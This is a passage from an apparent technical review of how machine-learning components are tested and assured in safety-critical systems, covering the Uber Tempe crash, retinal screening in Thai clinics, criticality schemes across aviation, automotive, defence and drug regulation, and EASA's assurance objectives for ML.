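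In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) found similar effects when they connected planning software to several models that predict how other road users will move. More accurate predictions did not always lead to better driving, and some versions with up to 86% fewer parameters did as well or better. Driving also depended on whether a model's predictions stayed consistent from one moment to the next and whether they suited the planner.

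Testing on recorded data can also underrate a good model. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), open-loop scores often penalise valid alternatives to what the human driver did. If the driver passed an obstacle on the left, a model that would pass it safely on the right may score poorly.

### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The road was dry and had street lighting. The car, a modified Volvo, combined data from radar, lidar and a camera.

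The sensors found Herzberg in time. Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the investigators as saying that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. The article *Blind Spot* describes some of the steps in between. Combined, the accounts give this sequence:

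| Time before impact | What perception did | What the rest of the system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | Detected an object | Did not brake |
| Until about 1.5 seconds | Changed the object's class several times | Discarded its tracking history at each change and predicted no path into the car's lane |
| 1.5 seconds | Placed it partly in the lane but treated it as unmoving | Planned to steer around it |
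| 1.2 seconds | Identified a bicycle on a collision course | Abandoned the plan and held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 seconds | Kept tracking it | Began a gradual slowdown and alerted the operator |

Discarding the history turned a labelling error into a prediction error. Software estimates an object's speed and direction by comparing its positions over time. After each reset it had too few positions to do this, and it treated Herzberg as stationary although she was walking towards the car's lane. A more accurate classifier might have prevented this by giving her the same label throughout. A tracker that kept its history when the label changed might also have prevented it, even with the same classifier.

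Uber had built in a one-second delay before braking to avoid reacting to false alarms, and this delay used up most of the remaining time. Roughly calculated, a car at the road's speed limit of 45 miles per hour covers about 113 metres in 5.6 seconds, and firm braking at 7 metres per second squared stops it within 29 metres. At 1.2 seconds before impact, 24 metres remain. Braking immediately would no longer have avoided the collision, but it could have cut the speed to below 20 miles per hour, ignoring the time the brakes take to respond. When the delay ends, 0.2 seconds before impact, only four metres remain.

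Other safeguards were also missing. Streetsblog USA reported that Uber had disabled the Volvo's factory automatic braking, which Uber said was incompatible with its own system. According to *Blind Spot*, Uber's developers had also disabled their own system's emergency steering and braking because these behaved erratically. The only remaining safeguard was the operator, who was looking down towards her phone. Fortune (2019) reported that she was watching a video, and that Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one less than five months earlier. The NTSB gave her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, which also bears on how far human supervision can be relied on as a safeguard.

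Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg correctly and started braking more than four seconds before impact. This is the company's own estimate, and it does not isolate the effect of a better classifier because Uber had changed much of the system by then. A test that checked only whether the detector found an object would have counted a success 5.6 seconds before the crash.

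### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

In medicine, the gap often appears before the model produces a result. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and doctors look for it in photographs of the back of the eye. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) evaluated a model on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all clear enough to grade.

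For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used a deep-learning screening system. They found that conditions in the clinics affected the model's performance, the nurses' work and the patients. Nurses often took photographs in rooms that were not fully dark, and the system rejected about a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. After a rejection, nurses could have to send a patient to a specialist elsewhere, even when they saw no sign of disease. Slow internet also delayed results.

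The laboratory figure was correct for the images that the system accepted, but the clinics needed a result for every patient. If a model classifies 95% of gradable images correctly but a fifth of all images are ungradable, only 76% of all images get a correct classification. The fieldwork is evidence that the screening service was less useful, but it did not measure how many patients came to harm, so it does not show that more disease was missed.

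Later results were better. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients in the Thai programme and reported 94.7% accuracy for sight-threatening disease. Ungradable images were one reason for referral, and regional retina specialists reviewed every image as a safeguard. A model can therefore be highly accurate outside the laboratory, although this result comes from a service that included specialist review.

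### Where better components did improve the system

The strongest counter-evidence comes from experiments that change the model and keep most other things the same. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), researchers at Waymo trained models of one design with increasing amounts of computation. Open-loop error fell steadily, and so did the number of failures in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues give the fitted curve as

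failures = *a* × *C*ᵇ + *K*,

where *C* is the amount of computation and *b* is negative. This supports using open-loop scores to compare versions of the same design. However, *K* is a floor that more computation does not remove. If *K* is above the acceptable number of failures, a larger model of the same kind will not be enough. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a similar levelling-off with more data: closed-loop results for a model that imitates recorded driving stopped improving much after about 20,000 scenes.

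The *Lao Siji* experiments by Gao and colleagues also include a case where both kinds of score rose. Retraining 5% of the parameters of openpilot, a driver-assistance model that keeps a car in its lane, raised its NAVSIM score from 80.5 to 88.7 and its AlpaSim score from 0.377 to 0.907. In *LaWanle*, the model passed 19% of AlpaSim turns at first, 51% after training on human drives, and 76% after training that included situations it had reached in its own driving. Without the examples from its own driving, it passed 9 to 15 percentage points fewer turns across the three simulators.

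Further training on a narrower skill did not help in the same way. The team pushed the car off course in simulation and taught the model to steer back. The retrained model then handled 23 of 27 pushes, compared with 14 for a version trained equally long without the new examples. But without pushes, its pass rate on turns was no higher than the other version's on any simulator, and was 17 percentage points lower on HUGSIM. It had learned to rely more on the supplied route, which on Odyssey can lie metres away from the correct lane at corners.

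Better component scores are thus most likely to carry over to the system when the test resembles the situations the model's own outputs will lead to, and when the score measures the effect of those outputs. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) gives an example of the second condition. Errors in the path a car would follow tracked closed-loop success better than errors in the individual steering and acceleration commands. Calculating that path required a model of how the car moves, so even this improved open-loop score depended on information about the system.

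## How the criticality of a function is set

Safety engineers often decide how much evidence a system needs before anyone has trained a model, by working out what would happen if the function failed. A test score cannot settle this if it cannot show how safe the system is. The engineers' analysis gives the function's criticality, which is how much depends on it, judged first by the severity of its worst credible failure.

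Criticality differs from the likelihood of failure. A parachute's release mechanism may rarely fail, but it is highly critical because the jumper dies if it does. Criticality also differs from autonomy, the degree to which a machine acts without a person. A robot vacuum cleaner works alone but can do little harm, whereas software that only suggests a radiation dose can kill a patient if the doctor accepts a wrong figure. The "high-risk" label in the EU AI Act is a legal category, not an assurance level. According to a legal update on Mondaq (2026), the label depends on the type of product or on a listed use, and it determines which legal duties apply.

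### Civil aviation

Aircraft developers begin with a functional hazard assessment. They list what each system does, consider how each function could be lost or go wrong in each phase of flight, and judge the worst credible effect on the aircraft and the people in it. As Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, explains, the severity of that effect then fixes both an assurance level and a quantitative safety objective, which is an upper limit on the average probability of the failure condition. For large aeroplanes, the usual values are these:

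| Severity | Worst credible effect | Limit per flight hour | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants, or a crew too overloaded to work reliably | 10⁻⁷ | B |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins or much more work for the crew, possibly some injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew, or discomfort for passengers | 10⁻³ | D |
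| No safety effect | None | No limit | E |

Each step up in severity divides the permitted probability by 100. In conventional equipment, this limit applies only to hardware, while the letter determines how rigorously engineers develop software and hardware. Pai expects regulators to require both the limit and the letter for ML components.

Pai's example is a camera system that looks for No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew if the aircraft is approaching a restricted area. The system can stop working without the crew noticing, give a warning when there is no sign, or fail to give one when there is. An earlier safety assessment confused the last case with a system that was not working, but a system that is running normally can also fail to give a warning.

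The safety assessment rates these failures as Minor, even though the aircraft could end up on a road used by cars. Pilots already look for the signs and slow down when they see one, so the warning only adds protection when the crew is distracted. In aviation, the severity class already accounts for what the crew would do. Pai excludes the system's automatic braking function from the assessment.

### Road vehicles

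Under ISO 26262, engineers rate the human response separately. They combine a malfunction with a driving situation, for example unwanted braking on a busy motorway, and call the pair a hazardous event. They then give each event three ratings:

| Rating | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Situation is very rare | At least 99% of drivers could avoid harm |
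| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Less than 1% of driving time | At least 90% could |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or death | 1% to 10% | Fewer than 90% could |
| 4 | – | More than 10% | – |

Exposure measures how often the situation occurs, not how often the equipment fails. The three ratings together determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. The standard uses a table, but adding the ratings gives the same result. A sum of 7 means ASIL A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. For lower sums, normal quality management is enough. A zero on any of the scales, for example because an event injures nobody, removes the need for an ASIL. When several hazardous events lead to the same safety goal, the goal takes the highest level among them.

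ISO 26262 covers malfunctions such as a processor fault or a coding error. If a detector misses a pedestrian in fog while everything is working as designed, a companion standard, ISO 21448, applies, and it does not assign ASILs. An ASIL therefore does not by itself cover the errors most typical of a learned model.

### Defence

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, has a scheme specifically for software, in which engineers combine severity with the degree of control the software has over the hazard. They do not use failure probability because the department considers it "difficult at best" to determine for a single software function and does not accept historical data as a basis for it.

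Severity has four categories, which include money and the environment as well as people. A mishap is Catastrophic if it could kill someone or cost at least $10 million, and Critical if it could permanently disable someone in part, put three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. Marginal mishaps cost someone a day's work or at least $100,000, and Negligible ones do less damage than that. The combination with control gives a criticality index, where 1 requires the most analysis and testing:

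| What the software does | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Acts with no safe opportunity for anyone or anything to intervene | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Acts but leaves time for independent safeguards, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Issues commands that something else must complete, or informs critical decisions, with redundant safeguards for each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
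| 4. Informs decisions, but nobody has to act on it to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. Has no effect on safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The second row groups some displays with some automatic controls. If an operator must act immediately on what a display shows, and a software fault would let the accident happen, having an operator does little to lower the display's criticality. When the accident could kill someone, such a display gets index 1, the same as fully autonomous software.

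These tables come from the 2012 text. GlobalSpec's catalogue entry, *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), lists a revision called Change 1, dated September 2023, as the current version. Slides published in 2023 by NDIA, the US defence industry's association, list a draft successor, MIL-STD-882F, as a planned step. NDIA slides from 2024 describe plans to ask non-government standards bodies whether they could write a replacement or adapt one of their own standards.

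### Decisions about drugs

In *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a scheme for rating the risk of models that produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. A company first states the question it wants to answer and the model's exact role in answering it. It then rates model influence, which is the weight of the model's output relative to other evidence, and decision consequence, which is the significance of the harm if the decision is wrong. These two ratings together determine the model risk.

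The FDA illustrates this with two invented cases. In the first, a drug under trial can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model's output alone determines which participants may go home after a dose instead of staying 24 hours for observation. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. In the second, a model checks the fill level of every vial of an injectable drug. Wrong volumes could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample from each batch, which makes the model's influence low and its risk medium.

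The FDA wants companies to rate the consequence without considering how they use the model. The batch measurements in the second case therefore reduce only the model's influence, and the consequence is still rated high. A footnote does recommend considering the probability of the harmful outcome as well as its severity. The document is a draft and leaves the ratings to the judgement of the company and the agency. Bilodeau (2026) reported in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among the agency's leaders had made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain.

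### EASA's levels of AI

EASA also sorts AI applications into numbered levels, but these describe the human's role, not the severity of a failure. At Level 1 the AI assists a person, at Level 2 a person and the AI work as a team, and Level 3 is advanced automation. The proposed third issue of EASA's guidance, which was open for comment until 12 August 2026, extends Level 3 to operations where the person is remote or absent.

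A Level 1 application can be more critical than a Level 3 one. The Visual Landing System is a Level 1 application that only assists the pilot, but it can contribute to Hazardous failure conditions. A machine that sweeps an empty hangar at night without supervision would be Level 3, but it could cause little more than minor damage, such as a scratched wall. EASA treats criticality separately from level, and an applicant needs to determine both.

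### One detector in two jobs

Suppose a camera-based detector detects people and objects in front of a moving vehicle. In its first job, it warns an operator who is also watching the way ahead. In its second job, it applies the brakes, and nobody is watching. The worst credible accident is a collision that kills someone. The table applies each scheme to an appropriate vehicle. The Minor rating comes from a published assessment, the one Pai uses for sign detection. The other ratings are illustrative.

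| Scheme | Warns the operator | Brakes by itself | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil aviation, taxiing aircraft | Minor: level D, 10⁻³ per hour | Hazardous: level B, 10⁻⁷ per hour | Two levels, with a limit 10,000 times stricter |
| ISO 26262, car in town | S3, E4, C1: ASIL B | S3, E4, C3: ASIL D | Two levels |
| MIL-STD-882E, army truck | Catastrophic, control category 2, 3 or 4: index 1, 2 or 3 | Catastrophic, control category 1: index 1 | Between none and two steps |
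| FDA matrix, by analogy | High consequence, low influence: medium risk | High consequence, high influence: high risk | One step |
| EASA's AI levels | Level 1 | Level 3 | Two levels, which describe only the human's role |

The collision is equally bad in both jobs. The first four schemes give different results because a person can still prevent the collision if the warning fails, but nobody can if the brake fails. Aviation counts this ability to intervene in the severity class, ISO 26262 in controllability, the Department of Defense in the control category and the FDA in model influence.

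The size of the change depends on how assessors judge the details. In the car, they might decide that drivers can cope so easily without the warning that controllability is zero. The warning would then need no ASIL, and the move to braking would take the function from no ASIL to ASIL D. In the truck, the outcome depends on what the driver can see without the detector. If the driver has a clear view through the windscreen, assessors could justify category 4, or category 3 if the truck also has redundant safeguards. If the driver steers at night by a screen and must react to it at once, the software belongs in category 2. The warning is then already at index 1, so the move to automatic braking cannot raise the criticality further.

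Automatic braking also adds a hazard. Unnecessary braking can injure passengers or cause a collision from behind, whereas an unnecessary warning is a distraction. In an aircraft, sudden braking at high speed during take-off could be Catastrophic. The Hazardous rating in the table therefore assumes that something outside the detector blocks its brake command at such speeds.

The more critical version, in which the aircraft brakes by itself, could nevertheless fail less often. Pai's aircraft taxis at up to 15.4 metres per second, brakes at 6 metres per second squared and has to detect a sign from at most 85 metres away. It therefore needs roughly 20 metres to stop. If a pilot takes three seconds to react, the aircraft travels another 46 metres, which leaves about 1.2 seconds to detect the sign. If the aircraft brakes by itself with no reaction time, the detector has about 4.2 seconds, so it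 processes more images of each sign and has more chances to find it.

### Severity alone or severity with other factors

Some engineers would set a function's criticality level by severity alone, because this avoids estimating how often software fails. Relying on such an estimate would also be circular, because a low predicted failure rate would reduce verification and leave the team with less evidence to check the prediction. Severity is also more stable, since a collision at a given speed does about as much damage whichever version of the model is running.

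No scheme in common use sets criticality by severity alone, which would require as much work for a function that matters once a year as for one that matters every minute. Even in aviation, the aircraft's size is also taken into account. For the smallest single-engine aeroplanes, guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration allows a catastrophic failure condition with a probability of up to 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, a thousand times the limit for an airliner.

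ISO 26262 makes the most allowance for rare situations, through its exposure rating, which can be manipulated. If an event has the highest ratings for severity and controllability and the situation is night driving, at 20% of driving time, exposure is 4 and the result is ASIL D. Narrowing the situation to rainy nights, at perhaps 2%, gives ASIL C, and narrowing it further to rainy nights on unlit roads, at 0.5%, gives ASIL B. The standard tells engineers not to lower the level by listing situations in too much detail.

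Exposure ratings pose a further problem for learned models, which often handle rare situations worst, like the fog at dawn or dusk in the test by Herd and colleagues. A low rating can thus reduce the proof required where the model is weakest. Counting exposure is still reasonable when deciding how much work a whole function deserves, since rare situations contribute less to total harm, but rarity is not a good reason to leave those situations out of the tests.

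### Credit for human control

All four criticality schemes allow a human's presence to lower the assigned criticality, and the ECSS space categories similarly depend on safeguards outside the software. The argument for this is that if pilots already avoid restricted areas by looking out of the window, an additional warning that sometimes fails leaves them no worse off. Treating that warning as the only safeguard could make a useful device too expensive to build.

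That holds only as long as the pilots keep looking. When a warning works well, people have a reason to pay less attention, and the better it works, the less practice they get at managing without it. Suppose drivers come to rely on the car's detector, and the share who could avoid harm after a missed warning falls from 99% to 95%. Controllability then moves from 1 to 2 and the level rises from ASIL B to C, although the car hasn't changed. If fewer than 90% could avoid harm, the level would be D, the same as for automatic braking. Engineers have to choose the rating before drivers have used the product. The crash in Tempe shows how badly the assumption of an attentive operator can fail.

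A formal duty to check the output does not by itself justify a lower rating either. According to the National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026), the acting head of the FDA's drug centre said that a human expert must review and approve any AI output before a manufacturer acts on it in quality work. The article objects that the agency has not explained how much review is enough. A reviewer who approves hundreds of outputs an hour formally meets the requirement but may catch few errors. The batch measurements in the FDA's vial example are a better reason for a lower rating because they do not come from the model.

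The same test works for the obstacle detector. The assessment can give credit for an operator who can see the obstacle without the detector and has time to stop. Even then, it helps to record the consequence separately, as the FDA does, rather than assign a single severity class. An engineer who later finds only "Minor" in the files may not realise that the rating depends on an attentive pilot. With "high consequence, low influence", the engineer would know that a death is possible and that the rating must change if the model's role does.

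### Small harms in large numbers

A scale based on the worst single event can also fail to account for harm that is slight each time but adds up because it happens very often. If a fleet flies 10 million hours a year, the limit of 10⁻⁹ allows one Catastrophic event per century on average from a given failure condition. The limit of 10⁻³ for a Minor one allows 10,000 events a year, most of which passengers would hardly notice.

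The effect is easier to see in the US defence standard, which gives severity in dollars. A fault that causes $60,000 of damage counts as Negligible, but 200 such faults cause $12 million of damage, which would be Catastrophic as a single loss. The standard partly allows for this in its general risk matrix, where engineers combine severity with frequency, including frequency across a whole fleet. A Negligible mishap that happens constantly is a Medium risk in that matrix, the same as a Catastrophic one that is very unlikely. But the matrix for software uses the software's degree of control instead of frequency. A fully autonomous function whose failures are Negligible therefore gets index 4 however many copies are in use, and receives only safety-specific testing.

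One defence of the worst-case scale is that no number of jolts is as bad as a death. Another is that manufacturers learn of frequent small faults quickly through warranty claims and complaints, but can't wait for crashes to reveal a dangerous one. It is reasonable to rate functions by their worst case and leave small faults to claims and complaints when the harms are independent of each other and someone notices them.

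Neither condition is certain with a learned model. Since all copies share the same errors, many can fail together when they receive similar inputs. If low evening sun makes one delivery robot stop unnecessarily, the effect is trivial, but if it stops 300 robots across a city within ten minutes, they could block ambulances. Engineers assessing a single robot would never list that event. They would have to treat the fleet as the system, define the simultaneous stop as a separate failure condition and rate its severity.

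## How qualification effort grows with criticality

Qualifying a function at a higher assurance level requires more tasks, independent checks on more of them, and stronger evidence. In its September 2026 conference paper, EASA says the effort should match both the safety risk and how much people rely on the AI. It applies the same reasoning to AI-based tools. For example, a program that labels training images needs to be qualified if nobody checks the labels, but may need no qualification if people independently check every label.

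### What a higher level adds

DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, grades its requirements most clearly. It lists objectives, which are results a team must achieve and document, and specifies the criticality levels at which each one applies.

| Level | Objectives | Objectives that need independence | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 30 | Every condition in every decision, shown to matter on its own |
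| B | 69 | 18 | Every outcome of every decision |
| C | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | 26 | 2 | No set amount |
| E | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

Independence means that the person who verifies the work did not produce it. At levels A and B, for instance, someone else must confirm that the software requirements comply with the system's requirements, while at C and D the developers may check this themselves. The number of objectives increases most between D and C. At level C and above, a team must also write and verify low-level requirements, which are detailed enough to write code from directly.

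EASA uses a similar scheme for machine learning in the second issue of its concept paper, EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Depending on the level, an applicant must satisfy an objective with independence, must satisfy it without independence, or may decide whether to satisfy it at all. The guidance lists 63 objectives under AI assurance, which covers data, training, testing and explanations for engineers. About two dozen of them appear to be mandatory at level C but optional at level D. Here are three:

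| Objective | What the applicant does | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalisation bounds | States a limit on how much worse the model could perform in use than in tests | Mandatory | Optional |
| Stability of the learning algorithm | Analyses whether small changes in the training data lead to a very different model | Mandatory | Optional |
| Input monitoring | Designs the system to detect inputs outside the conditions for which the component's performance is guaranteed | Mandatory | Optional |

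A generalisation bound might show, with 99% confidence, that the miss rate in use is at most half a percentage point higher than the measured rate. If the model missed 1% of runways in tests, the safety assessment would then use 1.5%. A level D applicant could present the measured 1% without a bound.

Much of the work appears to be mandatory at every level. Even at level D, the applicant must collect data that match the conditions of use, keep test data separate from training data, and test both the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft. The applicant must also check how the model performs in adverse conditions and record data in service so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

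The objectives do not specify how tight a bound must be or how much confidence it needs. An applicant must derive both from the component's safety requirements, which are stricter when a failure would be more severe. Two applicants might therefore need very different amounts of test data to satisfy the same objective.

The human's role also affects which objectives apply. Some apply to every AI application, while others apply only when the AI supports decisions or works with a person as a team. Two systems at assurance level C can therefore have different objectives. EASA expects its work on Level 3 (advanced automation) to add more.

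An applicant who cannot fully meet the objectives for learning assurance and explainability may add a separate safeguard, such as a monitor that switches to a conventional backup. EASA considers such a safeguard more likely to be necessary for critical functions. It cannot make up for gaps in the safety assessment or information security.

EASA's objectives describe what to show, but Werner notes that regulators have not yet issued guidelines on the tools and methods for showing it. To identify concrete methods, EASA oversaw a two-year research project called MLEAP, carried out by Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis.

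### An airport-sign reader at level D

*Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems* illustrates the work at level D, the second-lowest level, with a case study. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, from the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center, designed a hypothetical system that finds and reads the signs beside runways and taxiways. They wanted to know whether a neural network could satisfy DO-178C in its current form.

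The level the same network needs depends on how it is used. If it reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, it needs level D. If it warns the crew of a "do not enter" sign and then brakes unless the pilot overrides it, it needs level C. If it guides an aircraft with no pilot, it needs level B or A, depending on the aircraft.

For the first job, the team matched its work to the standard's objectives:

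| Objective at level D | What the team produced |
|---|---|
| Write the software requirements | Limits for the network, such as detecting more than 95% of signs, handling signs 10 to 30 pixels high and processing an image within 100 milliseconds |
| Check that requirements are accurate, consistent and traceable | Peer reviews of the written requirements and of the training images |
| Show that the program meets them | Tests on about 150 simulated images and 50 real ones |
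| Show that it is robust | Tests with poor light, poor visibility and text on objects that are not signs |
| Show that the tests cover every requirement | Test images sorted into folders named after the requirements, followed by a peer review |

The team made the simulated images with a flight simulator, using four American airports and varying the weather and time of day. They generated about 1,000 images and kept 500 for training, validation and testing. For the real images, the team took frames from cockpit videos on YouTube and labelled them by hand.

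Treating the training images as part of the requirements let the reviewers check that labels were correct and that the set covered the stated conditions, but they could not confirm from the images what rule the network would learn.

The network detected more than 99% of the signs in the combined test images. Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that a team could meet all the necessary objectives at level D. They left out installation on aircraft hardware and the planning and quality-assurance work, because conventional methods cover these. No authority assessed the system, and the researchers chose the numbers in the system requirements arbitrarily.

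The 99% score is weaker evidence than it appears. The team called its measure precision but divided the number of correct detections by the number of real signs, which gives recall. A network could get a perfect score on ordinary images while reporting many signs that did not exist. Only the robustness tests, which included images without signs, could reveal some of these false alarms.

The team also used the test images to improve the network. When the network did worse on them than on the validation images, the team examined the failures, corrected the data and retrained it until it passed. This is a sensible way to find errors, but the final score may be too favourable because each round adapts the network to those images. A fresh test set would have avoided the problem.

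The real-world test was small too. If each of the 50 real images contained one sign, a network that missed 5% of signs would still detect all 50 signs about 8% of the time.

DO-178C was not written for learned models, so it has no specific rules against these choices. A team can therefore meet DO-178C's level D objectives and still have weak evidence about how the model performs in use.

### Why the same network could not reach level C

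Dmitriev and colleagues identify two requirements that cause trouble at level C and above: verifying low-level requirements and analysing structural coverage. Training sets the network's weights, so there are no low-level requirements to verify. Structural coverage has the weakness Goodloe described, and Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer add in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can achieve 100% coverage.

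Dmitriev and colleagues propose several alternatives. Engineers could measure which ranges of neuron activity the tests reach, or generate airport driving scenarios statistically instead of choosing them by hand. In service, a monitor could raise an alert if the neurons' activity falls outside the range recorded on normal images. The team says these methods need further evaluation.

They also suggest combining dissimilar ML components so that a level C function needs only level D work on each component. For now, EASA rules this out by not allowing applicants to lower the assurance level of items inside an ML component.

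### Rules and standards in late 2026

EASA's table has columns for the highest levels, but EASA initially accepts ML components in aircraft only at levels C and D. Of the two taxiing detectors compared earlier, it would therefore consider the one that warns the pilot (level D) but not the one that brakes by itself (level B). EASA's reasons are limited experience with its guidance and a lack of accepted ways to meet some of the harder objectives at high criticality.

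EASA's limit is stricter for air traffic control and other ground systems, which use assurance scales called AL and SWAL. In EASA's table, AL 3 and SWAL 2 are in the same column as aircraft level C, yet EASA excludes both for now. It accepts only the lower ground levels, where generalisation bounds and many other objectives appear optional.

The guidance is also the basis for binding rules, according to EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*. EASA published its first proposal, a set of detailed specifications that responds to the EU AI Act, on 10 November 2025. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not published its responses by September, according to AVweb. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual parts of aviation.

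The rule proposal remains cautious. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it initially limits the criticality of AI systems and forbids safety-related systems from continuing to learn in operation. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that authorities should certify AI to the same standards as any other aviation system and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical use. If authorities applied this position literally to image recognition, they would exclude most neural networks above level D because the networks lack low-level requirements.

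The joint standard from SAE (ARP6983) and EUROCAE (ED-324) is also unfinished. The committee's slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), described a seventh draft with objectives graded by the effect on safety. The first SAE ballot had produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still listed ED-324 as under development, and EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

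| Document | Status | Highest level in aircraft | Highest level on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper, issue 2 | Guidance since March 2024 | C | AL 4, SWAL 3 |
| EASA's first rule proposal | Responses to comments pending in September 2026 | Limited at first | Limited at first |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | C | AL 3, SWAL 2 |

A team cannot use the draft standard if the safety assessment assigns a level above these limits. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the working group has not agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B. A second issue of the standard will cover more ML techniques, including reinforcement learning.

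### Approvals so far

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has chosen to learn from individual projects before writing general rules. The clearest result so far comes from a small Collins Aerospace neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, describe how the company and the FAA agreed on what evidence to provide.

Collins submitted a description of the network and its operating conditions, the data and training process, and test results. The FAA then approved an issue paper, a formal record of how the company could show compliance for this function. The FAA did not reduce the assurance required for the network, even though the function is level D and the pilot makes the decision.

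The function was also a good first case because engineers can presumably calculate the right answer for any test input, which they could not do for a network that recognises runway signs. They would use the conventional algorithm that the network replaces, though it needs much more computation.

Approving a method of compliance does not approve a product, and Bezzecchi and colleagues do not report that the cruise-level function has been certified. They wrote that several manufacturers had applied to EASA and that the first formal approvals were expected by the end of 2025. In its conference paper of September 2026, EASA describes AI as "already being explored" in aircraft and lists guidance, research and a rule proposal among its recent work, but no approved product. This omission is only weak evidence that the approvals were late, because the paper is not a register of approvals.

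Regulators in medicine have gone further. In 2018 the FDA authorised a system that screens for diabetic retinopathy without a doctor interpreting the images.

### Road vehicles, general industry and nuclear power

Aviation grades evidence by assurance level, but the main documents in other fields use different approaches. An overview of AI by ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, includes two international documents from 2024, one for road vehicles and one for industry in general.

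The road-vehicle document, ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI. Developers start from the vehicle's safety requirements, derive requirements for the AI system and its data, and use evidence to argue that these requirements are met. The document covers faults and the errors a model makes while working as designed. It does not replace ASILs with new levels for AI.

ISO/IEC TR 5469 provides guidance on functional safety in general but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for class I, class II needs additional methods, and class III has no known adequate methods. The report separately addresses how a system uses the technology, for example whether the AI makes safety decisions or has no influence on safety. A small model that engineers can fully inspect might therefore belong to class I even in a critical role,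 while a large image network would be harder to qualify in the same role.

In a 2024 joint paper, the nuclear regulators of the United States, Britain and Canada consider both the consequences of a failure and how much the AI acts on its own. Their approach resembles EASA's, but the paper offers broad principles instead of a table of objectives.

Unlike severity levels, ISO/IEC TR 5469 explicitly distinguishes technologies by how well engineers can assess them. EASA's ceiling at level C has a similar effect, but it applies to simple ML components and deep networks alike.

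### Does more process make a model more reliable?

The case for graded effort comes from conventional software. People make mistakes when they write requirements and code, reviews and tests find some of them, and more thorough checking should find more. Even for conventional software, much of the support is the good safety record of airborne software, and that record does not separate the effects of different assurance levels.

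Some errors in learned models are human mistakes. A person may label an image wrongly, copy a training image into the test set, or convert the model incorrectly for aircraft hardware. Reviewers can find and correct all of these. Other errors come from learning by example and remain even when everyone has followed the process, so another review of the documents will not necessarily reduce them.

The FAA has raised a related concern about the draft ED-324. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it objects that the standard emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. The FAA expects applicants to set requirements for six characteristics and show that the deployed system meets them:

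- how closely the model's outputs agree with the expected ones
- how it behaves inside and outside its operating conditions
- its expected error in use
- the statistical confidence in its outputs
- how much small changes in the input affect the output
- how completely the data cover the valid inputs

In their slides, SAE International and EUROCAE describe the standard as objective-based and performance-based. The process is meant to limit development errors and unintended behaviour, while system-level requirements govern performance and data quality. They also state that a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This makes sense only if "correct" means the model meets its performance threshold, not that every output is right.

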